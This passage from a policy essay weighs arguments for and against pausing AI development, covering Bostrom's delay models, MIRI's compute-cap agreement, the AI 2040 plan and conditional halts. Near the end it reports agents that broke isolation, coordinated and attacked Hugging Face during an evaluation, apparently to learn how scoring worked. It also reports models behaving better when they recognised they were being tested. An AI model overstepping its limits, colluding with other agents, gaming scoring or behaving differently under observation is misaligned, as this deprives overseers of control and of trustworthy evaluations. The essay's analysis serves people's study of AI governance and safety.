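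The basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly death risk of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan only if people die at the same rate at every age. In a world of 8 billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. The rate is lower because most people alive today are not yet old.

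At that lower rate, the loss from waiting a year at 20 per cent risk is only a little over half a percentage point. If safety improved by 10 per cent a year, the best wait would be several years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and a war or pandemic could raise it sooner, so the correction applies mainly to the first years of a delay. But most of the disagreement about AI slowdowns is about delays of a few years.

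### Why the model favours a late pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. Later it would slow again as they ran out of easier problems.

Bostrom's multiphase model divides the time after AGI becomes available into four stages. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately, and launching it then would carry a 20 per cent risk. The lengths and rates below are his assumptions, and the last column follows from them.

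| Stage | Length | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| 4 | Indefinite | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, the combined length of the first two stages. During the second stage, the risk falls by more than three percentage points in a year, well above the reduction needed to justify waiting. In the third stage, it falls by only about half a point a year, which is slightly too little even at the actual death rate.

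The best pause is often brief in Bostrom's other scenarios too. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 per cent a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent and 3 years for 80 per cent. But if medicine had already cut mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year by the time AGI arrived, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1.

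Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could bring AGI forward. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan in the model is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before deploying it widely.

If Bostrom is right, a frontier pause today would come at the wrong time. It would use up years in which safety research makes only moderate progress, and leave less patience for a pause later, when that research would progress fastest. But the argument assumes that the danger arises only at launch, and that nothing terrible happens while researchers study an AGI they have not yet deployed. It also assumes that somebody will be able to stop at that point. One LessWrong commenter compared the plan to speeding towards a cliff and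 pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom acknowledges that fierce competition leaves less room for a voluntary pause, and that the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

The burst of safety progress is plausible, but the rates of 70 and 25 per cent are not measurements. If researchers learned much less from the finished system than expected, there would be little reason to hurry towards it. If nobody could enforce a late pause, an early one might be better than none.

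### Waiting for evidence

Unlike the earlier models, Bostrom's last model doesn't assume that people know how dangerous a launch would be. When AGI becomes available, the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system every time their work has reduced its risk by a fifth. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes.

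The average risk across the seven possibilities is 40 per cent at the first test. On Bostrom's assumptions, a pass lowers that estimate to about 24 per cent, which strengthens the case for launching soon, while a failure raises it to about 64 per cent, which strengthens the case for continuing to work.

Bostrom compares the best policy that responds to test results with the best fixed delay. The test-based policy does better in all eight of his scenarios, though it doesn't always lengthen the wait. In one scenario, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent of expected utility. Bostrom says this is partly because he assumed that tests would be infrequent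 and not very sensitive.

He adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, which is also a problem for the if-then commitments AI developers have made.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general version of this argument in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas. If a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the decision open has value in itself, which economists call option value.

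Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe launch is worth 100 and a dangerous one −60, so launching today is worth 20 on average. If waiting a year lowers the value by 5 but reveals whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 45 on average, because developers will launch only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore better, even though launching today has a positive expected value.

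Pausing before launching superintelligence has option value only if people learn something during the pause. The launch may be as irreversible as any decision could be, which seems to favour waiting, but deaths during the pause are irreversible too. The option-value argument therefore supports a conditional halt combined with good tests much more than a pause of fixed length.

### Counting future generations

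In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting the people who might live in the future. He now summarizes the paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.

If future generations count, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a very long delay, because extinction would destroy such a long future. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives. A delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for it. If only existing people count, however, even a one-year delay must reduce the risk by nearly two percentage points to be justified in the basic model.

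Even slight concern for future generations changes the result. One LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, the wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the selfish policy. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

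The commenters mainly disputed whether people actually care about future generations. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, argued that they plainly do, citing the long-term planning behind climate policy and nuclear waste storage. He also argued that, under the person-affecting premise, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Another commenter replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, and cited a survey in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

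Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might deserve some influence, like one group in a "moral parliament". He also thought that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to giving equal weight to all possible future people. He may well be right about governments, but that isn't enough to justify an early launch. As the 10 per cent example shows, someone can give future people less than equal weight and still favour a longer wait.

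The premise is a problem even for readers who count only existing people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in another comment that a count of healthy life-years leaves out things people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom had suggested that the wish to protect children might roughly cancel out the wish to save ageing parents. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

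The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar criticisms and adds one about consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's model doesn't establish what people would accept either. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

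Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient would presumably make the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could still inform it. But unlike a patient who chooses surgery, a developer who launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests also differ. In the basic model, at a risk of 20 per cent, a person with 10 years left to live should wait another year only if it lowers the risk by at least about 7.9 percentage points. For someone with 60 years left, 1.3 points is enough. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

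Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. The accusation has some basis, since the paper's abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". But it concerns the paper's presentation, and the calculations could still be correct.

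A commenter's thought experiment challenges the use of expected lifespan more directly. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The commenter found the second deal horrible and the first even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. His answer is reasonable, but it means that anyone using the model to argue against a pause needs a further moral argument.

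### The premises behind the objection

Bostrom's models compare harms and benefits and always give an answer. The paralysis objection is about consistency, so a delay whose benefits far outweigh its harms can still be vulnerable to it.

The paralysis objection to a strong precautionary principle with no thresholds requires only two premises. It must be plausible that delaying AI would result in deaths, and failing to prevent deaths must count as causing harm. The second premise is disputed.

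Versions of the principle with thresholds are harder to use against a pause. Under the version that applies to harms of at least 100 million deaths, a delay would reach the threshold after about 19 months if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, and after a little over three years if it would prevent half of them. Slow spread of the treatments after a launch would make little difference, since a later launch would push back the whole process.

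This version also requires some evidence for each step by which the pause would lead to deaths. A defender of the pause could reply that nobody has shown that superintelligence would cure ageing, but this reply works only if there is stronger evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that the evidence on both sides is good enough, and that a five-year frontier pause would cut the risk of human extinction from 20 per cent to 5. The pause could cause up to 310 million deaths but would save 1.2 billion lives on average. Although it is clearly worthwhile by that count, it fails the consistency test because its side effects could exceed the threshold of 100 million deaths. If the threshold were a billion deaths, any pause shorter than about 16 years would pass, as long as delayed cures were the only serious side effect. Extinction from AI would still exceed that threshold, because it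 would kill 8 billion people.

Human extinction is a less arbitrary threshold than a billion, which someone could say was chosen to produce this result. Delayed cures alone cannot cause extinction, because new generations would continue to replace the people who die of old age.

A critic who cites forgone cures as an objection to a principle with that threshold must claim that extinction is no worse than the separate deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom's remark that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is persuasive only on such a view. This means setting aside future generations and the wish of many living people for humanity to continue. The critic must also assume that superintelligence would greatly extend most people's lives and that safer technology could not do so in time.

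Even then, the critic has shown only that the principle has conflicting implications. To show that a slowdown would do more harm than good, the critic must also argue that safety research would advance too slowly to justify the delay. For short delays at a risk of 20 per cent, this means that research would reduce the risk by less than about half a percentage point a year at current death rates, or less than 1.9 points a year on Bostrom's figures.

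A pause might also contribute to extinction by leaving the world exposed to other dangers or by backfiring, which Bostrom lists many ways it could do. An objection based on these risks would not depend on forgone cures and would still apply if future generations counted.

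## Pausing only the most capable models

Supporters of a frontier pause expect it to block far fewer of AI's benefits than a blanket pause would, because people could keep using the AI they already have. They also expect it to remove most of the danger, because the systems they fear most don't exist yet. Whether they are right on either point depends on which models the pause covers.

### Where to draw the line

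One approach is to ban a specific kind of AI, such as superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for such a ban in October 2025. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it.

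A ban like this permits every AI system short of superintelligence, so it appears to restrict little. But developers cannot tell beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. The draft agreement defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and inspectors cannot safely wait to see whether a model meets that definition. To enforce the ban, governments would need a second threshold that they could check much earlier.

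Training compute is the usual measure for deciding which models to pause. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. According to the draft, limiting models by what they can do would be better, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses compute as a stand-in.

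Governments could also ban certain research. If they limited only compute, developers could still build more capable models by improving their algorithms.

Whichever line governments choose, they must decide which activities it applies to. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates limits on training from limits on post-training (further training of a finished model) and on inference (running a model). If no dangerous model exists yet, governments can limit training and let people run the models they have. If one already exists, a ban on new training comes too late, and governments have to control how people use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "off switch" with several levels, so that governments could stop some AI activities without stopping all of them. It doesn't specify exactly which activities could continue.

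### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produced all three of these papers. Its draft agreement, from November 2025, answers many of the questions that the earlier two left open. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that enforces these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
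| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| Post-training of older models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap is lower than one might expect from a pause on "frontier" models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The proposal sets the cap low partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, which would need less compute to reach the same capability.

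People could keep running older models, including those above the cap. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments couldn't recall them anyway. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track them. The coalition could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the cap. Researchers could keep working on drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

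The research ban is broader than the word "frontier" suggests. It covers better methods for training general models, methods for training them across many scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research but consider it necessary.

Enforcement would begin by requiring each country, within 120 days, to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On MIRI's assumptions, such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities and could, for example, require slow connections between chips, which permit inference but make large-scale training impractical.

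Research is harder to inspect. The coalition would interview scientists, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make monitoring them conceivable, but a small group working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. If a project persisted, the coalition would use sabotage or military force as a last resort.

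The agreement has no end date, and the authors expect it might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The United States and China would both have to approve any lasting increase in the cap. If they disagreed about whether the conditions had been met, the limits would stay.

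### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, proposes a frontier pause that begins later and permits much more. The group describes its detailed scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the scenario's six authors.

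The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies would keep training models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls this a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities.

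MIRI's agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures plan would create vast numbers of expert-level systems and try to contain them in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs and human monitors would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander says these methods would not hold a superintelligence. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview. AI Futures gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

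Alexander gives four reasons not to go more slowly. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties often have. Inspectors might find only 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project could make dangerous progress with the rest in a little over a decade. Training will get cheaper, which will make cheating easier. Waiting longer for advanced AI also prolongs people's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers it might help prevent.

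That last reason is a version of the paralysis objection, and he treats it as a matter of degree. He thinks the danger from AI falls during a delay while the total danger from other sources rises, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He is only guessing that this point is decades rather than centuries away, but his reasoning compares the two dangers, which a strong precautionary principle doesn't do.

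A moving ceiling also requires somebody to decide when to move it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another response to the plan, argues that the plan contains no decision procedures, despite its detail about making computing visible to governments. This is a serious gap, because two governments could each see everything in the other's data centres and still disagree about whether the next model was safe to train.

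### What people would give up

Existing models could still do a lot of good during a pause. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would transform society about as much as the internet did, over roughly twenty years. This is plausible, because businesses and hospitals can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. But it's a forecast by someone who favours a slowdown.

Alexander's own scenario suggests how much the world might lose under a low ceiling. Economic growth reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and AI cures various diseases. He expects a cure for cancer by 2035. MIRI's agreement would prevent anyone from building the expert-level systems that produce these gains. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", so the figures are not evidence of what would happen. But supporters of a pause can't easily dismiss them entirely, because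 anyone who thinks that AI might be a few years from superintelligence has reason to think that somewhat weaker systems would be extraordinarily useful.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. The draft says that a halt "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits among the drawbacks.

The medical exemption could recover some of what is lost. A model that reads scans or predicts how a drug will bind to a protein should qualify easily, but one that reads the whole scientific literature, forms hypotheses and plans experiments is much closer to the general reasoner that the agreement is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how much major cures depend on systems of the second kind, but if they mostly do, exempting medicine won't recover them.

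Ageing and disease kill 62 million people a year, which gives a rough upper limit on the lives lost to a delay. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of these deaths, delaying it from 2030 until 2040 could result in up to 620 million deaths. If the expert-level systems in the AI Futures plan began preventing as many deaths in 2035, the figure would fall to 310 million. A 20-year halt under MIRI's agreement could result in 1.2 billion deaths.

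All three figures exceed the threshold of 100 million deaths in the earlier worked example, so every pause would fail the consistency test if the evidence for each step were strong enough. With a threshold of a billion deaths, the ten-year delay would pass but the 20-year halt would fail. If the threshold were human extinction, forgone cures would not count against any of them. The real losses would be smaller if stronger AI prevented only some of these deaths. But limiting a decades-long pause to frontier models does not by itself keep the number of deaths below the threshold. To pass, such a pause needs either a very high threshold or good reason to doubt that stronger AI would save so many people.

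### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A compute cap limits capability less as the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. MIRI's draft agreement, citing a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, says this requirement has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, models trained at an unchanged cap would become more capable every year.

Suppose governments cap training compute at 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what happens if efficiency improves threefold a year, as in that estimate, or sixteenfold, an assumed rate for a much worse case. The middle columns give the compute developers would have needed at the start to match a model later trained at the cap. The last two give the cap governments would need to keep capability at its starting level.

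| Years after the start | Equivalent compute, 3× a year | Equivalent compute, 16× a year | Cap needed, 3× a year | Cap needed, 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

After three years, developers would get 27 times as much out of the same compute at the lower rate and 4,096 times as much at the higher one. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could then match the original 10^25 run in about nine months at the lower rate and in less than two days at the higher one.

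More generally, if a dangerous model needs *M* times as much compute as the cap allows, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the cap prevents that model for this many years:

Years of protection = log *M* / log *g*

A hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years at threefold annual progress and about 20 months at sixteenfold. Making the cap ten times stricter adds only about two years in the first case and ten months in the second.

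Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same analysis, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Even if an agreement could cope with threefold gains, a jump like that might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might not need large numbers of chips.

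The cap could also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement claims, without giving evidence, that about 90 per cent of this progress depends on scale, meaning that the new methods work, or are worth having, only in large training runs. If the figure is roughly right, researchers who couldn't do large runs would find fewer improvements, and the cap would weaken more slowly than the past rate of progress suggests.

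However, people might get more out of existing models without training new ones, for example by giving them more computing power per problem. The draft mentions this as an early sign that limits on training may not be enough. It describes letting people run the models of August 2025 as fairly safe, because they didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and, as Astral Codex Ten notes, coding agents took over quickly in early 2026. A pause that started today would begin with stronger models, and governments might have to limit inference as well. People would then lose some of the benefits that a frontier pause is supposed to preserve.

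### Lower the cap, restrict research or accept a leak

Governments could keep lowering the cap. At first the cap would affect only large developers, but over time it would reach university laboratories and small companies. In the faster case in the table, the cap after three years would be below the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring.

The pause would also get harder to enforce. MIRI thinks a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. With 1,000 chips it's unclear, and below 100 it may be quite difficult. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over four years. MIRI warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it considers monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

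MIRI proposes restricting research so that the cap can stay where it is. If the restrictions work, they preserve the pause's protection without home inspections. But someone has to decide which research to permit, and a better training method developed for a medical model might work just as well for a general one. Scientists would face penalties for pursuing or sharing forbidden ideas. MIRI hopes the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but admits that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

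The AI Futures plan also slows algorithmic progress, but it has companies publish nearly everything about how they train models so that outsiders can check their safety. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that publishing would help someone find and spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to them if the political will appeared.

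Another participant argued that if Chinese and American officials shared an efficient algorithm that nobody else knew about, each government could run it without the other finding out. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too frightened of the technology to use it. Restricting research could delay this problem, but keeping the results secret wouldn't solve it.

Governments could instead leave the cap and the research alone and accept that the pause will leak. The pause would then gain them a few years. That may be worth doing, since short delays often turn out best in Bostrom's models when safety research is advancing quickly. MIRI says that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The protection from a leaky cap depends on what researchers learn before it stops working.

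As a middle course, a commenter on the AI Futures plan suggested that governments tightly restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms improve, and thought that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. That is much longer than the formula gives for a fixed cap with a hundredfold margin, so gaining that much time would require a very large margin or a sharp slowdown in algorithmic progress.

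Lowering the cap and restricting research both widen the pause. A government that does either has to count more drawbacks than the handful of giant training runs it prevents, including the laboratories it inspects, the research it forbids and the treatments that those laboratories or that research might have produced. A cap that stays narrow avoids most of those drawbacks but protects less every year.

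### Overhang

Even a pause that works could leave the world in more danger when it ends. Chip factories would keep producing chips, and companies would install them to run existing models. If the pause collapsed, developers could use those chips for training. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without the delay. AI would then improve much faster, and people would have less time to notice and correct problems.

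Algorithmic improvements can build up in the same way. Suppose researchers keep finding them under the 10^25 FLOP cap but use them only in small models. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, a developer who then broke the cap with a run of 10^26 FLOP would match a run of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. If computing power had also grown tenfold, so that the run used 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent would be 2.7 × 10^28, because the two kinds of overhang multiply.

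Raising the cap in small steps would help if the pause ended as planned. Developers could test each generation of models before building the next, and governments could pause development again if something went wrong. But the steps wouldn't help if the agreement broke down, because nobody would be enforcing them.

Kokotajlo proposes making the build-up reversible. If the agreement failed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, which would return the race to roughly where it had been. But they would have to do this just as they stopped trusting each other, and each would be tempted to keep its own. Keeping the chips in a few declared places would make them easier to disable, but governments would still have any algorithms discovered in the meantime.

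MIRI's draft agreement tries to prevent the build-up instead. The coalition could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, and the research ban would slow algorithmic progress. MIRI also considered a stricter version that would destroy existing chips and shut down production. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. MIRI rejected this version because it would also end the useful work that existing models do on those chips.

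These measures make a frontier pause less likely to lead to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A pause that led to that catastrophe would fail the consistency test even with extinction as the threshold. But the measures also reduce the pause's advantage over a blanket pause, because limiting chip production leaves fewer chips for running existing models, including any that hospitals and scientists use. If governments instead let computing power grow freely so that people can use AI more widely, they keep those benefits but increase the danger if the agreement fails.

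## Halts triggered by evidence of danger

A frontier pause requires sacrifices from its first day, even if the models it stops would have been harmless. A conditional halt lets development continue until a stated sign of danger appears. If the sign never appears, nobody gives anything up, so the proposal seems to avoid most of the paralysis objection. But it leaves people exposed to any danger that the sign doesn't reveal in time.

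### The parts of a conditional halt

A complete commitment has five parts. This example adapts a proposal from 2023 and adds an outside decision-maker:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there |
| Test | It completes 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks, with 80 per cent reliability |
| Required action | The developer stops training more capable models |
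| Condition for resuming | The developer shows that the danger will not arise |
| Who decides | An independent auditor |

Many commitments omit one of these parts. A halt with no condition for resuming could last a week or several decades. If a commitment names no outside decision-maker, the company that would lose money by stopping also judges whether it has to stop.

Commitments also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the example, the developer may continue unless a test reveals the dangerous ability. A stricter commitment would require the developer to stop unless it could present a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm.

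### From the surgical pause to if-then commitments

In March 2023 an open letter signed by thousands of people asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year among people who thought AI was dangerous, none of whom would defend the six-month pause. One complaint was that companies needed six months to prepare their next big models anyway.

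Some of them preferred what the blog calls a surgical pause. Like Bostrom's late pause, it would come just before dangerous AI arrived, when researchers could study more advanced systems. Its length would depend on the leading developer's lead over its rivals. If a hostile rival were two years behind, the leader could pause for slightly less than two years and still finish first. Astral Codex Ten points out that the leader might not know how close the danger or the rival was. Supporters could only suggest being very conservative about both.

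A conditional halt replaces that guess about timing with a test. Its supporters in 2023 also expected it to be popular, because it would not require anyone to give up anything they were already doing and because evidence of danger would increase the political will to stop.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how several companies could halt together. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume once adequate safeguards are in place. Companies could do this voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. The scheme addresses the risk that competitors will soon build the same dangerous model if one developer halts alone.

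Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put a conditional halt into its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before those safeguards were in place.

Holden Karnofsky gave such promises a general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release until they are ready. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon would need strong protection against theft and misuse. Karnofsky treated the halt as a fallback that a developer could avoid by preparing its safeguards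 early enough.

### Why a conditional halt looks cheap

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. The probability of a halt is:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

If each halt causes the same losses as an unconditional pause, the conditional policy's expected losses from halting are 17 per cent of those from an unconditional pause. If a halt always prevents the harm, the policy provides 80 per cent of the protection an unconditional pause would.

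Now suppose the test detects only 40 per cent of dangerous models. This halves the protection but lowers the expected cost only slightly, to 13 per cent, because there are as many false alarms as before. A poor test therefore costs only a little less than a good one, and more than two thirds of the halts it causes are mistakes.

The table also includes a strict auditor who catches nearly every dangerous model but rejects half of the safe ones. The last column gives the chance that a model that passes is dangerous.

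| Test | Expected cost | Protective force | Danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80%, 10% false alarms | 17% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Detects 40%, 10% false alarms | 13% | 40% | 6.9% |
| Detects 95%, 50% false alarms | 54.5% | 95% | 1.1% |

The chance of missing a dangerous model grows as developers build one model after another. If five successive models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 41 per cent. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is about 10 per cent with the better of the two ordinary tests and about 27 per cent with the worse one.

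Even these figures are too high unless every warning comes in time and the developer always obeys it. If only 75 per cent of warnings come early enough, and developers stop in 70 per cent of those cases, a test with 80 per cent detection keeps just 42 per cent of the protection (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70).

The low expected harm doesn't by itself satisfy Steel's consistency test, because a halt that does occur has the side effects of any other pause. By the earlier estimate, a halt that delayed superintelligence by more than about 19 months could lead to 100 million deaths. A version of the principle with that threshold could recommend a short halt but not a long one, so the condition for resuming matters a great deal.

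A conditional halt has one advantage over the frontier pause. A version of the precautionary principle could demand observed evidence, such as a test in which a model escaped its controls, before requiring anyone to stop. After such a test, the danger from AI would meet that threshold, but the claim that superintelligence would soon cure ageing would not. This version would therefore recommend the halt without also recommending against it. However, it is difficult to get that evidence before it is too late to use it.

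### When the harm comes before the test

Many people in the AI industry now favour a version of the conditional halt in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that such a halt would begin too late even if the auditors were never wrong. Like the commenter who objected to Bostrom's late pause, he compares it to braking only near the edge of a cliff.

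More specifically, he worries about theft. A company that holds back a dangerous model still has the model and the methods for making it. Spies could steal either one and use it without safeguards. A test of whether a model is safe to deploy would not detect this danger, because the risk of theft depends on the company's security rather than on the model.

A model can also do damage during testing. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they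 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Defenders of conditional halts can reply that testing should start earlier. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grew fourfold. A developer could also set the trigger well below the level at which it expects real danger. Either change makes a late warning less likely, but a lower trigger also produces more false alarms, which makes a conditional halt more like the frontier pause it was supposed to improve on.

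Waiting may also make international coordination harder. Westover notes that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, and more reason to believe a company that has already accepted the losses of stopping. If a trigger came suddenly, governments might also have only weeks to negotiate an agreement that would normally take years. Supporters of conditional halts expect alarming evidence to make those negotiations easier. A shocking test result could well have both effects, making governments willing to act but leaving them too little time to reach an agreement.

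### When the test misses the danger

Tests measure how a model behaves when people examine it, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models misbehaved less when they recognised that they were being tested.

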